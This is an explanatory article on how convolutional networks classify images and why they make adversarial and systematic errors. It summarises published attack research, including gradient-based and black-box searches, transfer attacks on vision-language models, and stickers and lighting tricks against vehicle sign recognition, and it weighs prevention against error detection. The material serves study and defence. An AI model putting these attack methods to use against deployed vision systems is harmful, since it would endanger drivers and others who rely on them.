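# Why convolutional networks make adversarial and other systematic errors, and when to detect errors instead of preventing them

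## How a convolutional network classifies an image, and what counts as an error

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. CNNs are most often used for classification, which means assigning an image, such as a photograph, a medical scan or a frame of video, one label from a fixed list. They do this well on average, but they also make the same kinds of errors repeatedly. A change too small for a person to notice, a shift of one pixel or an unfamiliar background can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and the network often assigns a high probability to the wrong label. Engineers can try to build a network that makes fewer errors, or accept that some will remain and try to catch them before anyone acts on them. Choosing between the two requires some understanding of how the network turns pixels into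 a label.

In 2012 a CNN called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and CNNs dominated image recognition for most of the following decade. *On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026) puts the turning point at 2021, when transformers arrived in computer vision. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, near or far. Both designs are now in use. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in its chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks*, still counts CNNs as a cornerstone of computer vision alongside transformers. A later chapter, *Modern Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes ConvNeXt, a CNN that matches one major family of vision transformers.

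CNNs remain common where data or computing power is limited. According to *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), developers put both CNNs and transformers on edge devices (small computers that process images on the spot), because CNNs respond quickly and use little energy while transformers rank highest in accuracy. CNNs are the most widely used image models in radiology, and *Clinical AI in Radiology* attributes the slower clinical uptake of transformers to their need for large amounts of data and computation. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found CNNs in 115 of 127 studies and transformers in 25; some studies used both.

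### Filters and feature maps

A computer stores a greyscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour photograph as three such grids, for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid, often 3 × 3, of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the image. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, whose values measure how strongly each patch matches the filter's pattern.

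With X for the image, K for the filter and u for a constant called the bias, the entry of the feature map at row i and column j is

H(i, j) = u + Σ K(a, b) · X(i + a, j + b),

where the sum runs over all nine combinations of a and b from −1, 0 and 1. Take a filter whose three rows all read −1, 0, 1, with a bias of zero. On a patch of uniform brightness the products cancel and the sum is 0. On a patch whose left and middle columns are black (0) and whose right column is white (1), the sum is 3. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges that run from dark to light.

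A layer contains many filters, and each one produces its own feature map. A simple nonlinear step follows, usually replacing every negative number with zero, and the next layer applies its filters to all of these maps together. Each layer combines neighbouring entries from the one before, so a number deep in the network depends on a wide region of the original image. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later layers to larger arrangements of them.

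A convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* calculates the difference for a layer that turns a 1000 × 1000 image into a 1000 × 1000 map. If every output had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 10¹² weights. Using the same weights at every position cuts that to about 4 million, and limiting the filter to a 3 × 3 window cuts it to nine. With 3 × 3 filters, a layer that turns a colour image into 64 feature maps has only 1,792 adjustable numbers, whatever the size of the image.

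### Pooling and stride

A classifier must give one answer for the whole image, so the network shrinks its feature maps along the way. Pooling replaces each small block of a map with the block's largest value (max-pooling) or its average. Stride is the number of positions the window moves between calculations. A stride of 2 halves the height and width of the map, and many modern networks use stride-2 convolutions instead of pooling in their middle layers.

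Pooling removes the effect of some small shifts in the image, but not all. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* gives an example in which a max-pooling layer reduces each 2 × 2 block of a 4 × 4 feature map to its largest value. The map contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Moving the 1 from the first column to the second keeps it in the same block, so the pooled map stays the same, but moving it on to the third column puts it in the next block and changes the pooled map.

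Stride can also cause a shift too small for a person to notice to greatly change the numbers inside a network. Suppose a row of a feature map reads 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Taking every second entry, starting with the first, gives all ones. If the row shifts by one position, taking the same entries gives all zeros. Signal engineers call this aliasing, and it occurs whenever a pattern varies too fast for the sampling to capture.

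### From scores to probabilities

After the last convolutional layer, most current CNNs average each feature map into one number. In ResNet-50, a CNN used in many studies of error, this leaves 2,048 numbers per image. For each class, the network multiplies these numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get the class's raw score, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results.

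Suppose a network has only three classes and gives an image the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network classifies the image as a cat. The largest probability, here 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and many systems use it as a measure of confidence.

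Two features of the softmax matter for errors. First, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, while doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the probability of "cat" to 0.87 without changing the order of the classes. Second, the probabilities always sum to 1 over the classes on the list, so if the photograph shows a horse, the network still divides the full probability among cat, dog and fox.

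Training usually adjusts the network's weights on labelled images to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the animal is a cat and 2.41 if it is a fox. As Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains, the penalty keeps falling after the answer is already right, so training can keep pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 without improving accuracy. An MSP of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine in ten such answers are correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned against reading it that way, but also found that wrong answers tend to have a lower MSP than right ones, so the MSP can be useful for ranking answers even when it is a poor estimate of the probability that they are correct.

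### What happens when the image moves

People often credit CNNs with a built-in indifference to position, which runs together two different properties. An operation f is equivariant to shifts if moving the image moves the output by the same amount:

f(shifted image) = shifted f(image).

It is invariant if moving the image leaves the output as it was:

f(shifted image) = f(image).

A feature map should be equivariant because it records where a pattern occurs, while the final label should be invariant, since a cat's position in the picture doesn't affect whether it is a cat.

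Convolution is equivariant because the filter has the same weights at every position. A pattern that moves three pixels to the right produces the same response three pixels to the right. Conversely, a layer that only takes weighted sums can be equivariant only if it uses the same weights at every position. If an image has a single bright pixel, the layer's output shows the weights attached to that pixel. If the pixel moves, equivariance requires the same output in a new place, so the weights there must be the same.

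Invariance has to come from elsewhere, for instance from averaging each feature map over all positions at the end. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover every shift. It weakens near the borders of the image, where part of the filter hangs over the edge. It also covers only shifts by whole pixels, as McGreivy and Hakim point out in *Convolutional layers are equivariant to discrete shifts but not continuous translations* (2022), whereas moving a real camera can shift the image by a third of a pixel. Stride limits the guarantee further, to shifts by multiples of the product of all the strides. A network with five stride-2 layers has an exact guarantee only for shifts of 32 pixels, 64 pixels and so on. A one-pixel shift may well leave the label unchanged, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

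*Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Biscione and Bowers, 2020) concludes that the architecture of most modern CNNs does not make them either invariant or perfectly equivariant to translation. It also shows that a CNN can learn invariance if its training images contain objects in many positions.

### Three kinds of error

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, separate errors by whether somebody caused them on purpose. A natural error is a wrong prediction on an image that nobody altered to cause it, such as labelling a photograph of a sleeping fox "cat". Such errors were not rare even in good ImageNet classifiers of the time, whose top-5 error Bahat and colleagues put at 4 to 5%. This means that the true class was missing from the network's five best guesses for about one image in twenty.

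An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. The network's wrong prediction is an adversarial error. Suppose the network correctly labels a photograph "fox". An attacker then brightens some pixels and darkens others, each by an amount too small to notice, until the label becomes "dog". Painting a dog over the fox would not count, since a person would then see a dog too. Researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure of distance.

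A systematic error recurs on an identifiable kind of input, or across many networks, rather than at random. For example, if all the foxes in the training set stood on grass, the network might label nearly every fox in snow "dog". Anyone who knew this pattern could predict that the network would probably mislabel the next fox in snow.

An error can be both systematic and natural, because "systematic" describes its pattern and "natural" describes its origin. For example, Biscione and Bowers trained a CNN from scratch on small images that always sat at the left edge of a black canvas. The network then failed to recognise the same images almost everywhere else on the canvas. These errors were natural because nobody had altered the test images to fool the network, and systematic because position alone predicted them.

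That case also involves a distribution shift, a difference between the images a network was trained on and those it receives in use. Fog, a dirty lens and heavy image compression are everyday causes. When researchers add blur or noise by a fixed recipe, without tuning it to the network's weaknesses, the resulting errors still count as natural. Gorbett and Blanchard's *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs* describes the test set ImageNet-A as a collection of "natural adversaries", but errors on it are natural errors, because its makers only selected photographs that a model had got wrong and did not alter them.

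### Preventing an error and detecting one

Prevention means changing the network, its training or its input so that the network makes fewer wrong predictions. For example, engineers can use more varied training images, or they can use adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked versions of its training images.

An error detector scores how doubtful each prediction is and flags those above a threshold, without changing the predictions. The score may come from the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the network's inner activations, or a comparison of its predictions for an image and a mirrored copy. What happens to a flagged prediction is a separate decision. A system with a reject option can withhold the answer and pass the image to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system gives an answer.

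The table lists ten hypothetical predictions, ordered by MSP, from the network that classifies images as cats, dogs or foxes. Image 8 is the cat from the worked example. The system accepts a prediction if its MSP is at least 0.80.

| Image | True class | Network's answer | MSP | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.99 | correct | accept |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.97 | correct | accept |
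| 3 | fox | cat | 0.95 | wrong | accept |
| 4 | dog | dog | 0.92 | correct | accept |
| 5 | cat | cat | 0.88 | correct | accept |
| 6 | fox | fox | 0.81 | correct | accept |
| 7 | fox | dog | 0.74 | wrong | reject |
| 8 | cat | cat | 0.67 | correct | reject |
| 9 | fox | fox | 0.58 | correct | reject |
| 10 | cat | dog | 0.45 | wrong | reject |

Without a reject option, the network answers all ten and gets three wrong, an error rate of 30%. With the threshold at 0.80, it answers six, so coverage is 60%. One of those six answers is wrong, so the error rate among accepted predictions is 1/6, or about 17%. The threshold rejects two errors, but also two correct answers. The remaining error is the fox that the network labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.95. A threshold of 0.96 would reject it too, but coverage would fall to 20%.

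These figures depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the detector ranks predictions without using a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random error as more doubtful than a random correct prediction, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The three errors and seven correct predictions in the table form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. Among the errors, image 3 has a lower MSP than two of the correct predictions, image 7 has a lower MSP than five, and image 10 has a lower MSP than all seven. The detector therefore ranks 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 14/21, or about 0.67.

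A high AUROC does not guarantee that most alarms are real, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution against relying on it alone when errors are much rarer than correct answers. In the table, two of the four rejected predictions are errors. If the network instead made only 3 errors in 100 predictions, and the detector still rejected two-thirds of the errors and two-sevenths of the correct answers, it would reject 2 errors and about 28 correct answers. Its AUROC would still be 0.67 if it ranked predictions as well as before.

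## Experiments that search for the smallest harmful change

An attack experiment starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and searches for a similar image that it misclassifies. A test set, by contrast, measures how often the network errs on a fixed set of images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran such a search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and named the images it found adversarial examples. Until then, researchers commonly assumed that a good classifier would give nearly identical images the same label, since a change too small to see doesn't alter what an image shows.

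### The first search

Treat an image x as a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1. Let r be a change to that list, and l a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest r that made the network label x + r as l, while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. They measured size by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

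c · |r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is the training penalty, calculated as if l were the true class. The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the prediction towards the wrong label, and the constant c sets the balance between them. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight so that the penalty falls. The search for a harmful change keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust each pixel instead.

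The team attacked several small networks trained on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), a network with about a billion weights trained on YouTube images, and AlexNet. For every image they tried on every network, they found a hard-to-see change that caused an error. They published a random selection of their AlexNet examples, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 AlexNet images was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

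Random noise did far less harm than tailored changes. Noise that made MNIST digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified.

The altered images also fooled networks not used in the search, an effect researchers call transfer. To test for transfer, the team trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half of the MNIST training images, and a third network on the other half. They altered test images to fool the first network, then tested all three networks on them. The table gives the resulting error rates.

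| Change to the test images | Network under attack | Different layer sizes, same training images | Same layer sizes, other training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that works (0.062 on average) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest change only just carries an image over the first network's boundary between two classes, so it often falls short of another network's boundary. A slightly larger change in the same direction transfers much better. However, none of these three networks was convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues showed only that the errors exist for AlexNet, and evidence that they transfer between CNNs came later.

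"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also calculates an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and multiplying all eight gives a limit of roughly 790,000 for the whole network. A small enough limit would have ruled out adversarial examples. AlexNet's is too large to do that, but it doesn't show that any real change grows that much.

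### Many small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples are rare but spread so finely among ordinary images that almost every photograph has one close to it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave too much like weighted sums.

Suppose a score is the weighted sum w · x of the pixel values. Adding a change η moves the score by w · η. With a perturbation budget of ε for each value, the most damaging choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, each by the full ε:

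η = ε · sign(w).

With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε · m · n. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. An aligned change moves the score by

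150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the attacker instead picks the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical movement is then proportional to the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

Both altered images differ from the original by exactly one step at every value, but the adversarial change has almost 400 times the effect of the random one. If the score is the gap between the logits of two classes, a shift of 5.9 can lower the probability of the right class from 95% to 5%. Stronger random noise does cause errors, which theory links to adversarial ones, but noise this weak has almost no effect.

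A deep network is not a weighted sum. Designers do, however, favour components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, so for small changes the gradient can stand in for w. This leads to the fast gradient sign method, which builds an adversarial example in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the training penalty, θ the network's weights, y the true label and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the penalty with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a CNN for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε at about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, the network got 87% of the images wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. On MNIST, with a much larger ε, a classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% wrong, which is evidence against depth or complexity as the cause of these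 errors.

The linear account may also explain transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, and if networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that harms one network should harm the others. When a deep MNIST network and a purely linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a strongly nonlinear one did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake, and later theories compete with theirs. Whichever theory is right, their method made attacks fast enough to use in adversarial training.

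### Stronger searches, and searches without the weights

A one-step attack relies on the gradient at the original image, which becomes unreliable as the image changes. Repeated-step attacks recompute the gradient after each small step and keep each pixel's total change within a set limit. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared the two approaches on Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet. For each attack, they drew about a hundred photographs at random and allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network still classified 30.4% of the images correctly after the one-step attack, but none after a repeated-step attack that targeted the class it had rated least likely.

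Minimum-distortion attacks, such as the one by Szegedy and colleagues, search for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. In the weighted-sum example, suppose the right class leads by a logit gap of 2. Each one-step change to a value can shrink the gap by 0.01/255, so changing 51,000 of the image's 150,528 values, about a third, is enough to close it. For a deep network, the attack treats the boundary between classes as locally flat, moves the image towards it, checks the label, and repeats until the label changes.

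Either kind of search can prove that an error exists within a certain distance, but a search that finds nothing may have missed an error that a stronger one would find. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than first reported. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can lower that limit.

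Attackers can also work without the network's weights. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes three approaches. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute network and tries them on the target. In the second approach, the attacker submits many slightly different images and tracks how the target's scores change. In the third, the target reveals only its final label, so the attacker adjusts an image and watches for the point at which the label changes. These methods usually need more queries or succeed less often than an attack with full access, but keeping the weights secret does not remove the errors. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews and benchmarks transfer attacks.

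### Confident answers to images of nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images without starting from a photograph. They wanted to know how high a probability a CNN would assign to an image in which a person sees no object. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to a population of images and kept whichever image received the highest probability for each class. One version changed pixels independently and produced images that looked like television static. Another changed a formula that draws the whole image and produced symmetric, repeating patterns.

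On MNIST both versions reached a median probability of 99.99% within 200 rounds. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median was only 21.59%, although for 45 of the 1,000 classes the algorithm found an image that scored at least 99%. The regular patterns reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many repeated a fragment typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". Erasing some copies often lowered the probability a little. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the network responds to local features more than to the overall structure of an object.

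No label on the list is right for these images, so strictly speaking they are not adversarial examples. They matter for error detection because the maximum softmax probability can be close to 1 on an image any person would reject. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so the region it assigns to "baseball" extends far beyond anything that looks like a baseball.

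Goodfellow and colleagues replied that such an elaborate search may be unnecessary outside ImageNet. They fed random noise to a CNN for CIFAR-10, and it assigned some class a probability above 0.5 for 93.4% of the noise images. They also found the problem in linear classifiers, but not in a strongly nonlinear network.

The evolved images give direct evidence of transfer between CNNs. Of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, 20.7% received the same label from AlexNet, a CNN of a different design, which is far more than chance would produce with a thousand classes. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network with evolved images as an extra class, the median probability it assigned to newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of the same retraining made no difference on MNIST.

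### Printed photographs, stickers and road signs

All of these attacks fed image files directly to the network. A camera adds blur, noise and changes of angle and lighting, any of which might destroy a delicate pattern. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered photographs on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and classifying the results. They let each pixel change by up to 16 brightness levels, which a person sees as slight noise at most. The one-step attack worked almost equally well in both forms, with accuracy at 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photographs. The stronger least-likely-class attack became much less effective, and accuracy rose from 1% on the files to 60% on the photographs, apparently because its finer patterns were easier to destroy.

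Attackers can allow for that loss during the search. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with changes of 2 to 16 steps and found that printing destroyed ordinary digital attacks. When the search accounted for the printed and photographed result, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

Other researchers made changes that people can easily see. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a small printed image that causes classifiers to report a chosen class wherever it appears in a scene, regardless of what else is there. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign. They had optimised the pattern over many photographs taken from different distances and angles. Their classifier labelled the sign as a 45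 mph speed limit, the target class, in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

The team had built that classifier themselves, and it only had to name a sign already cropped out of the picture. A vehicle must also find the sign in the full scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed the result for that reason, and Eykholt's group responded by extending the attack to a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported signs that consistently fooled one commercial system on the road.

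The broadest test on commercial cars found a much lower success rate. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from leading US brands against published attacks meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two combinations worked every time, so particular products have a serious weakness that is not visible in the average.

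Wang and colleagues traced part of the gap to memory. Once these systems recognise a sign, they keep it in memory until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could recognise it. If an attack succeeds with probability s at each of k independent moments, it hides the sign with probability sᵏ. For s = 0.9 and k = 10, that is about 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the system to register a sign that isn't there, since one success is enough. With s = 0.2, the chance of at least one success in ten moments is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real video frames are not independent, but the calculation shows why an error rate measured on single images can be higher or lower than the error rate of a whole vehicle.

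Physical attacks are no longer limited to stickers. Gupta and Passerone describe LED lighting that flickers in step with a camera's shutter, adding stripes to the image that people cannot see in the scene, and reflective patches that are inconspicuous until headlights strike them at night. In another study they survey, sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. Other attacks target laser scanners, infrared cameras and systems that combine several sensors. Most of this evidence comes from tests on research models or in simulators, and the tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks would succeed less often on the road.

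One recent case involves errors that need no attacker at all. A team led by Sara Rampazzi found that stripes and other repeated patterns can mislead systems that judge distance with two cameras, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Such a system takes a patch from the left image, finds the matching patch in the right image and measures the sideways offset between them. The nearer the object, the larger the offset. *DepthVanish* (2025) sets out why repetition causes trouble. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, the matching cost C at position x hardly differs between the true offset d and any offset that is a whole number n of repeats away:

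C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s).

Suppose an object 10 metres away produces an offset of 20 pixels and its stripes repeat every 5 pixels. A match at 25 pixels looks equally good, and would put the object at 8 metres. Rampazzi's team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of it close enough to trigger a response such as braking. A striped fence could have a similar effect. Conventional matching algorithms have the same weakness, so it is not specific to neural networks. Repetition alone does not always cause a large error. In one *DepthVanish* test, the estimated distance to a simple repeated patch 7 metres away was 7.1 metres.

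### Transformers and vision-language models

The linear explanation does not depend on convolution. Vision transformers also rely heavily on weighted sums and learn from gradients, so an attacker can run the same searches on them. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. A component called the vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, processes the images. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) introduces an attack that needs gradients only from this encoder, not from the much larger language model.

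The weights of commercial models are private, so attackers must either transfer attacks built on other models or query the target. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) cites an earlier attack that reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Newer models have replaced those three, but *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also reports highly transferable attacks on frontier models. Vision-language models therefore share the weakness, despite their greater size and broader training. It is harder to say whether they are more or less fragile than a CNN, because changing a written description is not directly comparable with changing a label from a fixed list.

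### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues accept that these errors exist but doubt that we can learn much about security from small-change experiments. They looked for a real product whose attacker would have to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border to evade detection, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer can make an image from scratch, so there is no original to match. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Stop signs also fall over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

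An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time, which resisted small changes to each pixel. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which left it readable, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

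Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, disagreed with part of it in a section of his own. He argued that a security engineer should care less about the total number of errors than about whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over from one network to another. Adversarial examples do well on all of those counts. He also thought it as unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present as to assume that one never is. Suppose a defence costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones, and that a share p of all inputs are attacks. The defence raises overall accuracy only if

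p > c / (c + g).

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 4 percentage points and raises it on adversarial inputs by 46 is worth using when more than 8% of inputs are adversarial. In a published comparison that Goodfellow used as an illustration, the threshold for one defended network was 7.1%. This calculation counts every error equally, so the threshold would be lower for a system in which adversarial errors do more damage than other errors.

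Researchers also have a scientific reason to keep changes small. If a change is too slight to alter what a person sees, the true label stays the same, so researchers can score millions of altered images without asking anyone to look at them. Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the small-change rule as a toy problem that could be scored this way, and hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the solutions had not carried over by 2018.

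Later physical attacks somewhat weaken Gilmer and colleagues' objection. Passers-by would notice a fallen sign, but a patch visible only under headlights could stay in place for weeks. They had already acknowledged that a subtle attack can give the attacker more time. Their criticism is strongest against the rule that no pixel may change by more than ε, which few of the physical attacks satisfy.

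Attack experiments show that the errors exist and that a capable person can trigger them on demand, but they cannot measure p, the share of inputs that somebody will actually attack. Other evidence on p is thin. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, which has many motivated attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who else would want to carry out such attacks. Successful attackers have little reason to publicise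 their methods, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that p is small. Gupta and Passerone rate attacks on a vehicle's sensors as needing only low to medium capability, which suggests that difficulty alone will not keep p small.

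## Controlled experiments with shifted, degraded and recombined images

An attacker searches for the change that does the most damage to a particular network. In a controlled experiment, the researcher chooses a change in advance, such as a one-pixel shift or a fixed amount of fog, and applies it to every image. If the network's label then changes, the altered property must be the cause, because everything else stayed the same. Errors found this way count as natural.

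### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

If one row of a feature map is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a max-pooling layer that keeps the larger value from each successive pair outputs 0, 1, 0, 1. Shifting the row one step to the left, with the first entry wrapping around to the right end, gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the layer outputs 1, 1, 1, 1. Averaging each feature map at the end, as many CNNs do, doesn't remove this difference, because the average rises from 0.5 to 1.

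The stride causes this, not the maximum. Taking the larger of each entry and its right-hand neighbour at all eight positions gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which averages 0.75 however the row is shifted. Pooling in pairs keeps only every second number, which includes both zeros in one alignment and neither in the other.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, connected this to the sampling theorem, a standard result in signal processing. Samples capture a pattern completely only if the sampling rate is at least twice the pattern's highest frequency. When a feature map r meets that condition, its value at any position x follows from the samples at positions xᵢ by interpolation, with a fixed weighting function B:

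r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ).

Summing both sides over every position gives

Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ),

where K is a constant. The sum over all positions doesn't change when the pattern moves, so the sum over the samples can't change either. A CNN that met the condition at every stride would therefore give the same final averages wherever an object stood, apart from effects at the border. Nothing in ordinary training makes a CNN meet it. Blurring a feature map before each stride helps, but the nonlinear steps that follow can put fine detail back.

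In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the strides multiply to 60, so the network is guaranteed to be exactly invariant to only one in 60², or 3,600, of the possible shifts. To check that stride was responsible, they trained two small CNNs on CIFAR-10, one with stride and one without. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the network without stride was perfectly invariant to shifts. Networks without stride need too much computation to be practical for large images.

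### How often it happens

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel each and counted how often a network's top label changed. They used the same shift for every image rather than searching for one that would cause an error. The result depended heavily on how they prepared the pictures. When they cropped a region and enlarged it to fill the frame, as in training, the label changed for 14% of images in one published version of ResNet-50 and 6% in another. When they shrank the whole photograph and placed it on a black background, the figures rose to 29% and 20%. Their headline figure of up to 30% comes from these shrunken pictures, which differ from what the networks saw in training.

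Azulay and Weiss concluded that training on shifted copies of images teaches a network to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training set. The networks they tested had all trained on random crops but were still sensitive to shifts. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, appear in a centred close-up of the face, so a network can do well in training without learning to handle a small terrier in a corner. The researchers measured how similar each test image was to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time, even with the ordinary cropping method. These errors are systematic, since how typical an image is predicts how likely a shift is to change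 its label.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test on newer networks with a shift closer to that of a slightly turning camera, where one column of pixels leaves the frame and a new column enters on the other side. Many earlier studies had used cyclic shifts, in which the column that leaves re-enters on the opposite side, as in the example above. Shifman and Weiss cut a 224 × 224 window from each 256 × 256 image and moved it by one pixel, using 1,000 photographs in which the object stayed inside every window.

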